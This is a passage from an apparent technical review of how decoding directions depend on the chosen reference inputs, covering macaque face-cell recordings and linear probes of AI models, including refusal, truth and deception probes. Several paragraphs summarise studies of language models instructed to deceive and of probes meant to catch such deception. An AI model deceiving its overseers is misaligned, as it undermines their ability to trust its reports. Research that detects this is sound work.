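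These correlations are good evidence that a site's responses to ordinary objects carry information about its preference for faces. But they concern the difference in average response between two groups of pictures, so they do not show that the same weights would predict which of two faces a site responds to more strongly.

Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, support the general view in another way. They used an algorithm that generates images and repeatedly changes them, based on a neuron's responses, to make the neuron fire more. One cell in the middle face patch fired 26 spikes per second above its background rate for human faces, 64 above it for the images evolved for that cell, and slightly below it for non-face objects. When people described one of these evolved images in a single word, only 19% wrote "face". Across all 39 images evolved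 for face neurons, only 4% of answers were "face", although the most common answer was "monkey", at 14%.

So a face cell can respond as strongly to some non-faces as to faces, and an experimenter who uses only ordinary photographs will not find those non-faces. A decoder reading many face cells would not necessarily mistake them for faces, because the algorithm evolved each image for one neuron, and the other cells may respond to it quite differently than to a face.

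In later work from the same laboratory, Vinken, Sharma and Livingstone (2025) argue in *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* that faces alone cannot characterize the tuning of face cells. To match face regions in monkeys with those in people, they compared responses to 700 photographs of natural scenes, most without a prominent face. The middle face patch corresponded best to the human fusiform face area, and a more anterior patch to a region near the front of the temporal lobe. This method avoids choosing a category in advance, but, as they acknowledge, it assumes that the 700 images are varied enough to tell different kinds of tuning apart. A response profile, like an axis, depends on the pictures used to compute it.

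### Axes from objects and axes from faces

Shi and colleagues directly tested the prediction of a single axis. They recorded from two face patches, one in the middle and one farther forward, in three macaques. The animals looked at a spot while 1,525 human faces and 1,392 other objects appeared for 150 milliseconds each, with gaps of the same length. The 60 picture features came from a joint analysis of 100 faces and 1,292 objects, which placed both in the same space.

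Shi and colleagues fitted two axes to each cell, one for objects and one for faces, using its average response between 50 and 220 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Their main analysis covers 151 of 563 units from the middle patch of one monkey. They kept a unit only if it preferred faces and each axis could predict some of its responses to held-out pictures of the same kind. The findings therefore concern cells that a linear axis describes at least moderately well.

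On the first two of the 60 dimensions, nearly all of these cells' object axes pointed toward the quadrant that faces occupy, and their angles had a standard deviation of 37.4 degrees. The face axes of the same cells pointed in many directions, with a standard deviation of 81.9 degrees. The weights of a cell's object and face axes also had little correlation, at 0.16 on the first dimension and −0.07 on the second.

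In one cell, for example, the object axis explained 62% of the variance in responses to objects and the face axis explained 54% of the variance in responses to faces, but the two axes pointed in opposite directions. The cell responded more strongly to objects with more face-like features and to faces that were nearer to the objects.

The object axes agree well with the finding of Vinken and colleagues. If a cell's object axis points toward faces, its responses to objects alone suggest that it will prefer faces. However, the object axes do not predict which individual faces will evoke stronger responses from the cell than others.

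### Ruling out the fit as the cause

Two fitted axes can differ even if a cell has only one axis. The simplest reason is noise, since unreliable responses give unreliable weights. To control for this, Shi and colleagues fitted an axis to a random subset of the objects and used it to predict responses to the held-out objects. This gave a benchmark for how well an object axis predicts responses to new objects. Face axes fell far below it, explaining none of the variance in responses to objects, and object axes did no better on faces.

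They also calculated how closely two axes agree when each comes from a different random subset of the same category, and divided the correlation between face and object axes by this value. The value is better understood as a correction for noise, because two random subsets of objects contain the same kinds of object, so neither requires the fit to extrapolate. They describe it instead as an upper limit that accounts for testing on unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

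Regression might also give every cell a similar object axis if the objects were spread unevenly through the feature space. To test this, Shi and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to each category, kept the 500 objects and 500 faces most probable under these distributions, and fitted the axes again. The object axes were still much more similar across cells than the face axes were. This difference disappeared when they randomly shuffled which response went with which picture.

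There is a mathematical reason to prefer Gaussian stimuli. Suppose that a cell's response is r = g(c · f), where g is any fixed smooth function, not necessarily a straight line. If the features have a Gaussian distribution, linear regression with unlimited data gives the axis

(average of g′(c · f)) × c

where g′ is the slope of g. The fitted axis therefore lies along c even though the cell is nonlinear. Its sign can change, however. If g rises to a peak and then falls, and most objects lie before the peak and most faces beyond it, the object axis points along c and the face axis points the opposite way. One fixed rule can thus produce a cell like the one with opposite axes. It cannot produce two axes at some angle in between, and many of the face axes that Shi and colleagues found were neither parallel nor opposite to the object axes.

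The order of presentation could also have affected the result. One monkey saw faces and objects in separate blocks, so it could have come to expect faces during a face block, or its cells could have adapted to them. Another monkey saw all the pictures in random order, and a third saw them both ways. The axes differed with both blocked and random presentation.

The most informative check on the fit concerns extrapolation. The 60 features leave out part of what AlexNet computes. They retain 80.9% of the variance in its description of objects but only 61.6% for faces, since the analysis that produced them used nearly thirteen times as many objects as faces. Suppose that a cell follows one linear rule, r = c · f + e · h, where h stands for the features left out and e for the cell's weights on them. A regression on f alone gives

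c + Be

where B describes how the omitted features vary with the retained ones in that set of pictures. Roundness, for example, may go with smoothness among objects but not among faces. B then differs between the two sets, and so do the fitted axes, although the cell's rule is the same for both. An axis fitted to objects would also predict responses to faces badly. This failure could look exactly like a change of code.

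To measure this effect, Shi and colleagues replaced the neurons with the 126 artificial units that most preferred faces, taken from the AlexNet layer that supplied the features. Each of these units has a single axis by construction. The analysis used the same pictures and the same 60 features, so the fit left out the same information and had to bridge the same gap between objects and faces. The units' face and object axes were still correlated, so these two limitations were not enough to make the axes unrelated.

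This makes a failure to extrapolate an unlikely explanation for the neurons, but the test has limits. AlexNet units have no noise, so the comparison with held-out objects is still necessary. They are also linear in AlexNet's features, whereas a neuron may depend on properties that AlexNet does not represent. Shi and colleagues partly addressed this by describing the faces with a second network, trained to recognize faces, and found similar changes in tuning over time.

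### A reversal after 100 milliseconds

The changes in the axes during a response are the best evidence that the code itself switches. Shi and colleagues fitted new axes in a 20-millisecond window that they moved along the response, rather than averaging over the whole response. The face and object axes were positively correlated between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and negatively correlated after that. The object axis had settled by 60 milliseconds, and the face axis only by 118.

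In the plane of the first two dimensions, 62% of cells in the middle patch clearly reversed their tuning to faces, as did 57% in the forward patch, somewhat later. Averaging over both phases probably caused part of the scatter of the face axes in the first analysis.

The early agreement shows that the regression can find a common axis when there is one, because it involves the same cells, pictures and features as the later disagreement. A fixed function with a peak also does not explain the time course, because it would give the same reversal in the early window as in the late one.

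New tuning appeared along with the reversal. Most of the reversal took place in the five main dimensions of a feature space built from faces alone, but even when Shi and colleagues excluded those dimensions, the early and late face axes were not positively correlated. One cell began to distinguish faces with close-set eyes and a sharp chin from faces with wide-set eyes and a round chin. The number of dimensions needed to account for 90% of the variance in the population's responses to faces also rose, from 79 to 91.

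Several simpler mechanisms could make the axis of a single cell change over time.

- *Strong responses.* The switch might follow any picture that drives the cells hard. But the 100 most effective non-face pictures drew responses 1.29 times as strong as the 100 least effective faces, and only the faces produced a switch.
- *Delayed responses.* If weaker responses arrive later, faces that a cell likes less could seem to become its favorites once the stronger responses have died down. In that case, the reversal should disappear when the fit includes only the faces that drove the cell best early on. It did not.
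- *Adaptation.* A cell may become harder to excite after a burst of firing. Shi and colleagues raised the firing threshold of model cells with a single axis, and the axes before and after remained highly correlated.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the cells first use a general code, which helps to detect faces, and then a face-specific one, which helps to tell them apart. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), the psychologist Shahab Bakhtiari, who was not involved in the study, says that the two sides had been looking at the same thing at different times. But timing can't explain the whole disagreement. Sharma and colleagues averaged responses over 150 milliseconds from their onset, which included some of the later phase, and the object axes of Shi and colleagues pointed toward faces throughout. The two groups also measured different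 things. One predicted how much more a cell responds to one category than to another, and the other examined how a cell ranks members of the same category.

The purpose of the switch is less certain. Johannes Fahrenfort, another psychologist interviewed by The Transmitter, suggested it could reflect a change in perceptual organization or conscious experience instead of a step from detection to discrimination. The evidence for better discrimination is fairly strong, since the faces that Shi and colleagues reconstructed from the late responses were easier to identify when they used enough cells. But this does not rule out Fahrenfort's interpretation, and one of the study's authors agreed that the two interpretations could describe the same event at different levels.

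The axis of these cells can also differ among faces. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which a cell's axis changed late in the response when the monkey knew the face. An axis fitted to unfamiliar faces may therefore not hold for familiar ones.

### Consequences for a decoder

The axes in these recordings are encoding axes, which can reverse while the difference of means between faces and objects stays the same. Suppose a cell responds to one picture feature, x, which averages 0 among objects and 4 among faces. Early on, the cell fires 10 + 2x spikes per second to any picture, so it averages 10 for objects and 18 for faces. Later, it still fires 10 + 2x to objects but 26 − 2x to faces. Its encoding axis for faces has reversed, but its average response to faces is still 18, so its weight in the difference of means is still +8.

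The reversal can make a decoder confuse one face with another. A face with x = 5 draws 20 spikes per second early and 16 later, while a face with x = 3 draws 16 and then 20, so a decoder that learned to distinguish them from early responses would mistake each for the other later. Shi and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they trained linear decoders to reconstruct faces from the cells' activity. Decoders trained on early responses failed completely on late ones, and vice versa.

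The linear discriminant for faces against objects can also change, because it uses the covariance within each set. If a second cell's firing rises with x in both phases, variation in x makes the two cells' firing correlate positively across faces early on and negatively later. This change in correlation affects the discriminant less when faces are rare in the training data.

For a reference shift from one kind of object to another, the object axes are the relevant ones. If the cells respond to objects according to these axes, the gap between the two reference averages has the following entry for cell i:

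c_i · (average features of the old objects − average features of the new objects)

where c_i is the cell's object axis. The face axes do not appear in it, so their scatter says nothing about how far the decoding axis will turn when clocks replace houses.

The agreement among the object axes bears on this question. If the object axes of all the cells pointed in the same direction and differed only in length, the average responses to every kind of object would lie on one line in the space of neural activity. If the average response to faces lay at the end of that line, as it would if faces followed the same rule, the difference of means would point the same way whichever kind of object was used as the reference. Because faces and objects share an axis in early responses, those responses may come fairly close to this case, but late responses may not.

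This is only a prediction. The object axes agree well in two of the 60 dimensions, and the other 58 could still change the decoding axis's direction. Shi and colleagues also compared faces with a single pool of objects. They tracked how well the cells separated faces from objects over time by measuring distances between population responses, which do not give an axis.

One of their measures comes closer to a decoding axis. For each picture, they correlated the pattern of activity across the face cells at 60–80 milliseconds with the pattern at 100–120. A negative correlation indicated a face, because the cells that responded most to a face at first tended to respond least later. The pattern that a face evokes therefore changes greatly within about 40 milliseconds, so a face decoder fitted to the first window may need new weights in the second, even with the same reference set. Studies that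 report different axes for a category should use the same time window before they attribute the difference to the stimuli.

### Training a decoder on more than one change

Ni, Huang and colleagues (2022) studied decoders themselves in visual area V4, an earlier stage of the same pathway. In *A general decoding strategy explains the relationship between behavior and correlated variability*, they asked whether animals read their own neurons with weights suited to one particular stimulus or to a broad range of them. Two monkeys watched two striped patches flash on and off. At a random moment, one patch reappeared at a new angle, and the monkey earned a reward by looking at it. The change in angle could be any of five sizes, which the monkey could not predict. Electrode arrays recorded an average of 39 units per day in one animal and 19 in the other.

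Ni and colleagues trained a linear decoder, which they called the specific decoder, to separate responses to the middle-sized change from responses to the starting orientation just before it. They then trained a second decoder on the same responses, but labeled them by whether the animal looked toward the patch. This "monkey's decoder" estimates the weights that the animal applies to its V4 cells.

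When a cue directed the monkey's attention to the patch, the monkey's decoder improved considerably, but the specific decoder barely improved. The monkey's decoder also did worse when the cells' random fluctuations were more strongly correlated with one another. This relationship had a correlation of −0.38 in one animal and −0.30 in the other. For the specific decoder, the correlations were −0.07 and 0.13, neither reliably different from zero.

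Ni and colleagues attribute this to the constraints of decoding many changes with one set of weights. A decoder for a single change can use weights that cancel the shared fluctuations, as the linear discriminant does. A decoder for many changes is less able to do this because its weights must follow the cells' tuning to all of them, and cells with similar tuning also tend to fluctuate together. In a simulated network of V4, a decoder fitted to every orientation showed the same sensitivity to attention and to shared fluctuations as the monkey's decoder.

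They then trained decoders on the real recordings to separate the starting orientation from one, two, three or four of the changed orientations. Decoders trained on more changes tended to predict the animal's choices better on trials with the middle-sized change, with a correlation of 0.44 between the number of changes in training and the share of choices predicted. Their performance also tended to match that of the monkey's decoder more closely from day to day, but this correlation was weaker, at 0.25.

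A correlation of 0.44 means that breadth accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in how well a decoder predicts behavior. The stimuli were also a mild test because the V4 responses to the six orientations lay approximately along a line, so the direction of the difference of means could not change much. A wider range of stimuli could show a larger or different effect.

The monkey's choices can show which of several almost equally accurate axes is closest to the one the animal uses. In this experiment, the choices better matched the axis from the broader training set, but the task rewarded the monkey for detecting any change. Ni and colleagues note that animals may use more specific weights in tasks that demand high precision.

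The result is only indirect evidence about how to choose a reference. Ni and colleagues broadened the concept set (the changed orientations) but kept the reference set (the starting orientation) fixed. A linear discriminant treats its two classes symmetrically, so broadening either one can turn the axis. But the benefit they found came from covering more of the changes the monkey had to detect. Testing whether a broader reference helps in the same way would require keeping the changed orientation fixed and varying the starting orientation.

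## Probes of AI models refitted with different non-concept inputs

In the face-cell recordings, noise and the choice of time window made it hard to tell whether an axis had really changed. Probes of AI models avoid most of this difficulty because a model normally produces the same activations every time it processes the same input, and a researcher can read every unit in a layer. To refit a probe against different non-concept inputs, the researcher needs only another batch of text or images.

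Researchers have refitted probes by drawing a new sample of the same kind of reference, switching to another kind (a reference shift), or relabeling items so that inputs once counted as lacking the concept now count as showing it. In many of these experiments, they also changed the concept examples, so the change in reference may explain only part of the difference between the two directions.

### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

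*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors to test whether a classifier's output depends on a concept that people understand, such as whether the output "zebra" depends on stripes. The analyst passes pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the classifier, then fits a linear decoder to separate the two groups by their activations at one layer. The decoder gives the vector v, which points toward the striped pictures. Some of the experiments used only 30 pictures of a concept, taken from a search engine.

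The next step measures how the zebra output responds to a small push along v. For one photograph x, the gradient of the output lists how fast the output rises as the activation of each unit in the layer increases. The photograph's sensitivity to stripes is

s(x) = (gradient of the zebra output at x) · v

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which s(x) is positive. A score near 0.5 means stripes have no consistent effect. Only the sign of s(x) counts, so a concept that raises the output very slightly for every photograph gets a score of 1.

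Even a random collection of pictures yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if a significance test shows that its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This guards against an unlucky sample, but not against a shift in the vector caused by the kind of pictures used for comparison.

They also ranked pictures by their similarity to some of the vectors, to check what the vectors represented. Among pictures of stripes, the vector for "CEO" ranked pinstripes highest, which they suggest may relate to the suits and ties that CEOs wear. The choice of reference pictures probably matters here, since random pictures contain few suits. If the reference pictures had shown other people in business clothes, suits would have contributed much less to the vector.

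The same paper describes a relative version, in which a contrasting concept replaces the random pictures. The analyst might train brown hair against black hair, or stripes against dots and mesh patterns. This is a reference shift with the concept set held fixed, and for the difference of means its effect is easy to work out. Let m_C, m_D and m_R be the average activations for concept C, contrasting concept D and the random pictures. Against random pictures, the two concepts have the vectors v_C = m_C − m_R and v_D = m_D − m_R. The relative vector is

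m_C − m_D = v_C − v_D

The random average cancels, so the relative vector does not depend on the random population at all, but it depends entirely on the choice of D. If v_C and v_D have the same length and a cosine of c, the cosine between v_C and the relative vector is

√((1 − c)/2)

The relative vector lies 45 degrees from v_C when the two concepts are unrelated (c = 0), 60 degrees when c = 0.5, and 72 degrees when c = 0.8. Kim and colleagues expect related concepts such as brown and black hair to have vectors that are far from perpendicular, and they recommend the relative version for these cases. Two analysts could therefore use the same model and the same pictures of brown hair and publish "brown hair" vectors that differ by 60 degrees or more.

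### New samples of the same kind

The smallest change an analyst can make is to draw new random examples from the same pool. In all four types of data they tested, Wenkmann and Garreau found that the vector's variance across such draws falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. For images, they used ResNet-50 and three other classifiers, with stripes, zigzags and dots as concepts. For tables, they used a small network that predicts income, with "male" and "female" as concepts. For text, they used a sentiment classifier and a small language model, with lists of positive, negative and neutral adjectives. For images paired with text, they used CLIP and LLaVA-1.5.

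The layer, the scaling of the activations and the penalty on large weights affected the variance at a given N much more than they affected the trend. A number of random examples that is enough for one model may therefore be too small for another.

Cosines better show how far sampling alone can turn a direction. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports on 150 probes that separate "recovering" from "failed" internal states in two language models. The researchers trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time, and compared the two versions that agreed least. The median cosine between their weights was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other, or angles of 33 to 35 degrees. For difference-of-means directions, the median cosine was 0.99, or 8 degrees. Any two of the five training sets shared three quarters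 of their examples, so directions from entirely separate samples would probably agree less.

*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compared directions computed from two halves of the same data in English, Hausa and Yoruba. In all 23 comparisons, the difference of means agreed better across halves than logistic regression weights did, and the statistical interval for this advantage excluded zero in 17 of them.

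Both experiments changed the concept examples along with the reference examples, but they still help in interpreting other results. A cosine of 0.8 between two logistic directions fitted to different backgrounds may be due to sampling alone, whereas the same cosine between two differences of means is more likely to reflect a real shift.

As noted earlier, inputs with a sensitivity near zero can keep the TCAV score unstable after the vector has settled. Wenkmann and Garreau call them "borderline points" and give the example of a score that is 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Suppose that with unlimited random examples an input would have sensitivity s. With N examples, the estimate has an error of typical size σ/√N, and the chance that it has the wrong sign is approximately

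Φ(−|s|√N/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If s is a tenth of σ, this chance is 16% with 100 random examples and less than 0.1% with 1,000. If s is a hundredth of σ, it is 46% with 100 examples and still 16% with 10,000. If s is exactly zero, the sign is a coin toss however large N is.

Borderline inputs of the same class can also flip together, because a small turn of the vector affects similar inputs in the same way. If 20% of the zebra photographs have zero sensitivity and always flip together, the score jumps by 0.2 from one run to another, even though the vector hardly moves. Averaging ten independent runs reduces the standard deviation of the score from 0.1 to about 0.03.

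More reference examples can also improve detection, at least on inputs of the same kind. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) considered a developer who has thousands of examples of normal behavior and only a few of misbehavior. They trained probes on one to ten spam emails, with either an equal number of legitimate emails or 1,750. For the five best probes, the larger reference set raised the AUC (the chance that a random spam message scores above a random legitimate one) by 0.045 on average. It also raised the share of spam caught by 9.3 percentage points, at a threshold that flags 1% of legitimate emails. On a test of honesty, adding more honest examples raised the AUC by 0.055 and the share caught by 3.4 points.

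These gains did not fully carry over to text messages, where the larger set of legitimate emails raised the AUC by only 0.012 and lowered the share of spam caught by 3.1 points. With 50 to 150 spam emails in training, it lowered the AUC by 0.011 and the share of spam caught by 5.9 points. The losses are small, and spam differs between emails and text messages, so the reference set may not be the only cause. Still, the losses are consistent with the expectation that a large sample of one kind of reference makes the probe more specific to that kind.

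### New datasets

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) provide the best-known evidence that concept vectors depend on the dataset, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They fitted two concept activation vectors for each of 32 concepts, such as "sofa" and "sky", in a classifier that assigns photographs to 365 types of scene. They fitted one vector with images from ADE20k, a collection of 19,733 labeled photographs, and the other with images from Pascal, which has 10,103.

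Both sets of vectors detected their concepts fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.92 for the ADE20k vectors and 0.88 for the Pascal vectors. But the average cosine between the two vectors for a concept was only 0.087, an angle of 85 degrees. The highest cosine, for "ceiling", was 0.267, or 75 degrees. The two vectors for "sofa" were almost exactly perpendicular, although their AUCs were 0.96 and 0.91. The paired vectors still have something in common, since only three of the 32 cosines are negative and unrelated directions would give about 16 negative cosines.

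Changing the dataset also affected other explanations of the same classifier. One method expresses each prediction as a weighted sum of concepts. Its leading concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is the different makeup of the datasets. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images, and bedrooms in Pascal tend to have a person or an animal on the bed. Each vector separates one dataset's sofa images from its other images, so changing the dataset changed both the concept examples and the reference examples. The experiment therefore shows that a vector depends on the dataset, but not how much of that dependence comes from the reference examples.

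The fitting method may also have lowered the cosines. Balp-Straffon and colleagues obtained nearly perpendicular directions from the same two sets of examples by changing only the method, and a classifier's weights vary more across samples than the difference of means does. Interpreting the figure of 0.087 would require the cosine between vectors from two separate halves of ADE20k. If that cosine were 0.9, nearly all of the disagreement would be due to the dataset, but if it were 0.2, much of it would be due to sampling.

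Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrained only the classifier's last layer to reproduce its original predictions, using images from either ADE20k or Pascal. The new layer reproduced 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, so ADE20k appears to be somewhat closer to the training data. The recommendation gives laboratories a common standard, but the resulting vector is still relative to one reference population.

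Some directions change much less. *RAS* (2026) computes a refusal direction from a Llama model's average activations for safe and unsafe prompts, and repeats this for five prompt sets, each with its own safe and unsafe prompts. The cosine between two of these directions averaged 0.939 over the ten possible pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.037. That corresponds to an angle of about 20 degrees, even though both the safe and unsafe prompts had changed. A difference of means changes this little when the distance between the two classes is large compared with the differences between prompt sets.

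Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, also studied refusal, but mostly kept the reference fixed. They used eleven categories of prompts that a model should decline or that it wrongly declines, including requests for help with crimes, requests that lacked necessary information, and requests for things the model cannot do. For ten of the categories, the reference prompts came from one shared pool of harmless requests. When they resampled prompts within a category, the resulting directions had a mean cosine of 0.96. Directions from different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular.

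The refusal directions were all measured from the same reference, the harmless requests. If the averages of two concept sets and the reference are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions from the reference have a cosine of 0.5. The typical cosines, which were near 0.5, therefore suggest that two kinds of refusal were about as far from each other as either was from the harmless requests. Changing the concept examples while keeping the reference fixed turned the direction by about 60 degrees. Differences in the concept examples may have contributed just as much to the disagreement between ADE20k and Pascal.

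Probes for deception raise the same problem because researchers create the examples by giving a model different instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained 2,000 probes on true facts that the model presented under either an honest or a deceptive instruction, varying the instruction pair, collection of facts, layer and tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in probe performance, compared with 2.5% for the collection of facts and 2.7% for the layer. This agrees with Noël's finding that new wording rotates a direction but new test items hardly move it. Because each instruction pair defines both classes, the result does not separate the effect of the honest instruction from that of the deceptive one.

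The examples used to train published probes vary even more widely. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight linear probes for truth, lying or deception and finds that they differ most in the makeup of their training data. Some probes separate true statements from false ones, while others separate a model's activations when it is told to be honest from its activations when it is told to deceive. The non-concept inputs of a "deception" probe may therefore be true statements in one study and responses from a model told to be honest in another.

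Two further experiments show how the background can enter a vector.

- *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares a direction for deception that a model was told to commit with one for deception that arose without such an instruction. The two became more similar after the researchers removed the direction that separates the two settings. This would happen if at least one of the vectors contained some of the difference between the settings, in addition to the difference between honesty and deception.
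- In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), each direction is the average difference between correct and wrong answers to 80 pairs of questions. In one pool of questions, the model's own probabilities favored the correct answer, and in the other they favored the wrong one. After projection, the two directions pointed in opposite ways, although "correct" and "wrong" had the same meaning in both pools. The difference apparently followed what the model found likely more than what was correct.

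None of these experiments isolates a reference shift. To do that, a researcher would keep the concept examples fixed and fit the probe against two or more kinds of non-concept input. The researcher would then compare the cosine between the resulting directions with the cosine between directions refitted on new samples of a single kind, and measure each probe's false alarms on every kind of non-concept input. The relative vectors of Kim and colleagues have the right design, but the angles given above for them were calculated from a formula.

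### An accurate probe and the intended concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested whether an accurate probe points at the intended concept. They replaced the concept examples and kept the reference examples the same. They probed ResNet-50 for 148 concepts, such as "horse" and "car". For each concept, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without it. They then applied this probe to more pictures without the concept until they had 50 false positives, pictures the probe wrongly classified as showing the concept.

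They trained another probe to separate these false positives, labeled as if they showed the concept, from the original non-concept pictures, so the training set for "horse" contained no horses. On real test pictures, half of which showed the concept, these probes were 74% accurate on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The cosine between the new and ordinary vectors for the same concept averaged 0.62. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two different concepts that occur in similar places, had a cosine of 0.44.

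Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the concept. The experiment does show that a probe can reach nearly normal accuracy without any examples of the concept. But the high cosine between the two probes is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ordinary probe was used to select the other probe's examples.

To calculate the effect of that selection in a simple case, suppose that the non-concept activations are Gaussian with covariance S_R, and that a researcher keeps only the pictures scoring above a threshold on a probe with weights w. The average activation of the selected pictures then differs from that of all the non-concept pictures by a multiple of S_R w. A linear discriminant trained to separate the selected pictures from the rest corrects for the covariance and, with unlimited examples, recovers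 the direction of w exactly. This would happen for any w, including a perfect horse detector or a random direction.

The information about horses therefore reached the second probe through the selection, even though none of its training pictures showed a horse. A fairer baseline for 0.62 would be the cosine that the same procedure gives with a random initial direction.

Their visual evidence supports the conclusion more directly. An image they generated to match the "car" vector contained vegetation and pieces of road. These features became much fainter when they removed the component the vector shared with its false-positive counterpart. For "building", the parts of a picture that raised the score often included an upper corner, which they suspect signals an outdoor scene. Roads and sky can enter a vector if they are less common in the non-concept pictures than in the concept pictures, and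 they then raise accuracy on any test set with the same imbalance.

The probes also had far more weights than training examples. Each of the 148 probes separated its 100 training pictures perfectly, so the 50 reference pictures did not surround the concept average, which Owen's formula requires them to do. When the separation is perfect, only the direction of the weights is meaningful, and it depends partly on the software's fitting algorithm, so two such probes can differ even if they use the same pictures.

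### Moving items from one class to the other

In the experiments so far, every input kept its label. Relabeling takes items out of the reference set and adds them to the concept set, so both averages change at once. It can also happen by accident. In the original data for *Geometric Evolution Maps*, about 72% of the pairs for "exfiltration" had their positive and negative labels swapped. If the mislabeled pairs resembled the others, a difference of means fitted to all the pairs would be 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44 times the correct vector, so it would point in the opposite direction.

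Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, trained probes on 21 language models using statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. Some statements were true and some false. Others were fictional, such as one that places Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, or synthetic, such as one that places the invented city of Norminsk in the invented country of Jamoates. The basic probe separated true statements from all the others. The researchers then moved one group of fictional or synthetic statements into the "true" class and retrained the probe.

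These changes were large. In the city domain, one of the moves added 1,752 synthetic statements to a class of 2,768 true ones, before the data was split into training and test sets. Stability was measured by the retraction rate, the share of true test statements that the basic probe called true and the retrained probe did not. Across models, the median rate stayed below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medical treatments and 0.08 for word definitions.

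The direction can change even when the retraction rate is low. The earlier example with two cells illustrates this if all the distances are doubled. Suppose that true statements have average activity (4, 4), false statements (0, 0) and fictional statements (0, 4). As before, each unit has a variance of 1 within each group, and the two units have a correlation of 0.5. When the reference is half false and half fictional statements, the linear discriminant points along (1, 0). When the fictional statements are moved into the "true" class and make up half of it, the discriminant points along (0, 1).

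The new probe's axis is at 90 degrees to the old one's, but with thresholds halfway between the averages, the new probe rejects only 1.9% of the true statements that the old one accepted. Both axes separate true statements from false ones, and the true statements lie far from both boundaries. The new probe mostly accepts fictional statements, which the old one mostly rejected. Dies and colleagues calculated stability only on true statements, so their retraction rates don't measure false alarms.

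They also ran a prompting experiment without a probe or retraining. They placed 100 fictional or synthetic statements in the prompt, followed by a true statement, and asked the model whether it was true, false, or neither. Here the retraction rate was the share of true statements that the model called true without the added text but not with it. For cities, the median rate was 0.51 or 0.53 with synthetic statements, depending on how the researchers had generated the names, and 0.27 with fictional ones. For word definitions, the rates were 0.49 or 0.67 with synthetic statements and 0.34 with fictional ones.

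These rates are far higher than those for the probes, but the difference is weak evidence that a model's activations are more stable than its answers, because extra text in a prompt changes the activations themselves, while relabeling changes only the classifier fitted to them. The prompting results are therefore no evidence about how a probe direction depends on its reference set.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested probes trained only on true and false statements, using 16 language models and the same three domains. The probes frequently gave a confident label of "true" or "false" to synthetic statements that were neither, even though a calibration step allowed them to leave a statement undecided. The apple classified as a face in the running example is the same kind of error.

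They then trained a separate probe for each class against the other two, so the reference sets for the truth and falsehood probes included the "neither" statements. These probes classified the three kinds of statement much better. The truth and falsehood directions were also not exact opposites, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad take as a sign that models do not encode truth and falsehood as two ends of one axis.

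The reference sets play a part in this result. With only true and false statements, which have averages m_T and m_F, the two differences of means are exact opposites whatever the model does, like the centered patterns for faces and houses. If "neither" statements with average m_N make up half of each reference set, the direction for truth becomes

m_T − (m_F + m_N)/2 = (m_T − m_F) + (m_F − m_N)/2

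and the direction for falsehood changes in the same way, with m_T and m_F exchanged. The two are now opposites only if m_N lies on the line through m_T and m_F, between certain limits. If all three averages are equally far apart, their cosine is −0.5. Their best probe uses a more complicated method than a difference of means, but it too compares each class with the other two. A cosine above −1 is therefore evidence about where the "neither" statements lie. It could occur even if, among ordinary statements, truth and falsehood were the two ends of a single axis.

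The last term of the formula adds half the gap between false statements about real things and statements about invented ones to the new direction. A probe with this direction may therefore classify a statement as true partly because its names are familiar. The synthetic statements cannot rule this out, because they all contain invented names. A better test would use statements about real places and medicines whose truth the model has had no chance to learn.

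## Matched reference sets

A matched reference set consists of non-concept inputs chosen to match the concept set in other specified properties. The proposed test for truth probes would use such a set, with real names in every statement. If familiar names are equally common in both sets, a decoder cannot tell the sets apart by name familiarity alone.

### How matching changes the direction

In the running example, cell C, which responds to straight edges, has a weight of −7. If the experimenter replaced the houses with objects that have as few straight edges as faces do, cell C would fire about equally to both sets and its weight would be about zero.

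More generally, suppose that each property of an input adds to the activity in proportion to its amount. Let v be the activity that the concept itself adds, b₁ the activity that one unit of property 1 adds, and p₁ the average amount of that property in a set. The difference of means is then

m_C − m_R = v + b₁(p₁ in the concept set − p₁ in the reference set) + b₂(p₂ in the concept set − p₂ in the reference set) + …

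with one term for every property that affects the activity. Matching a property removes its term. If activity depends on a property in some other way, equal averages are not enough and the two sets need the same distribution. If two properties interact, the sets also need the same combinations of them. The easiest way to meet all of these conditions is to pair each concept input with a non-concept input that closely resembles it.

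Even when a property is matched across sets, its variation within each set can still affect a linear discriminant. The resulting direction is also still relative to one reference population.

### Animals and objects of the same shape

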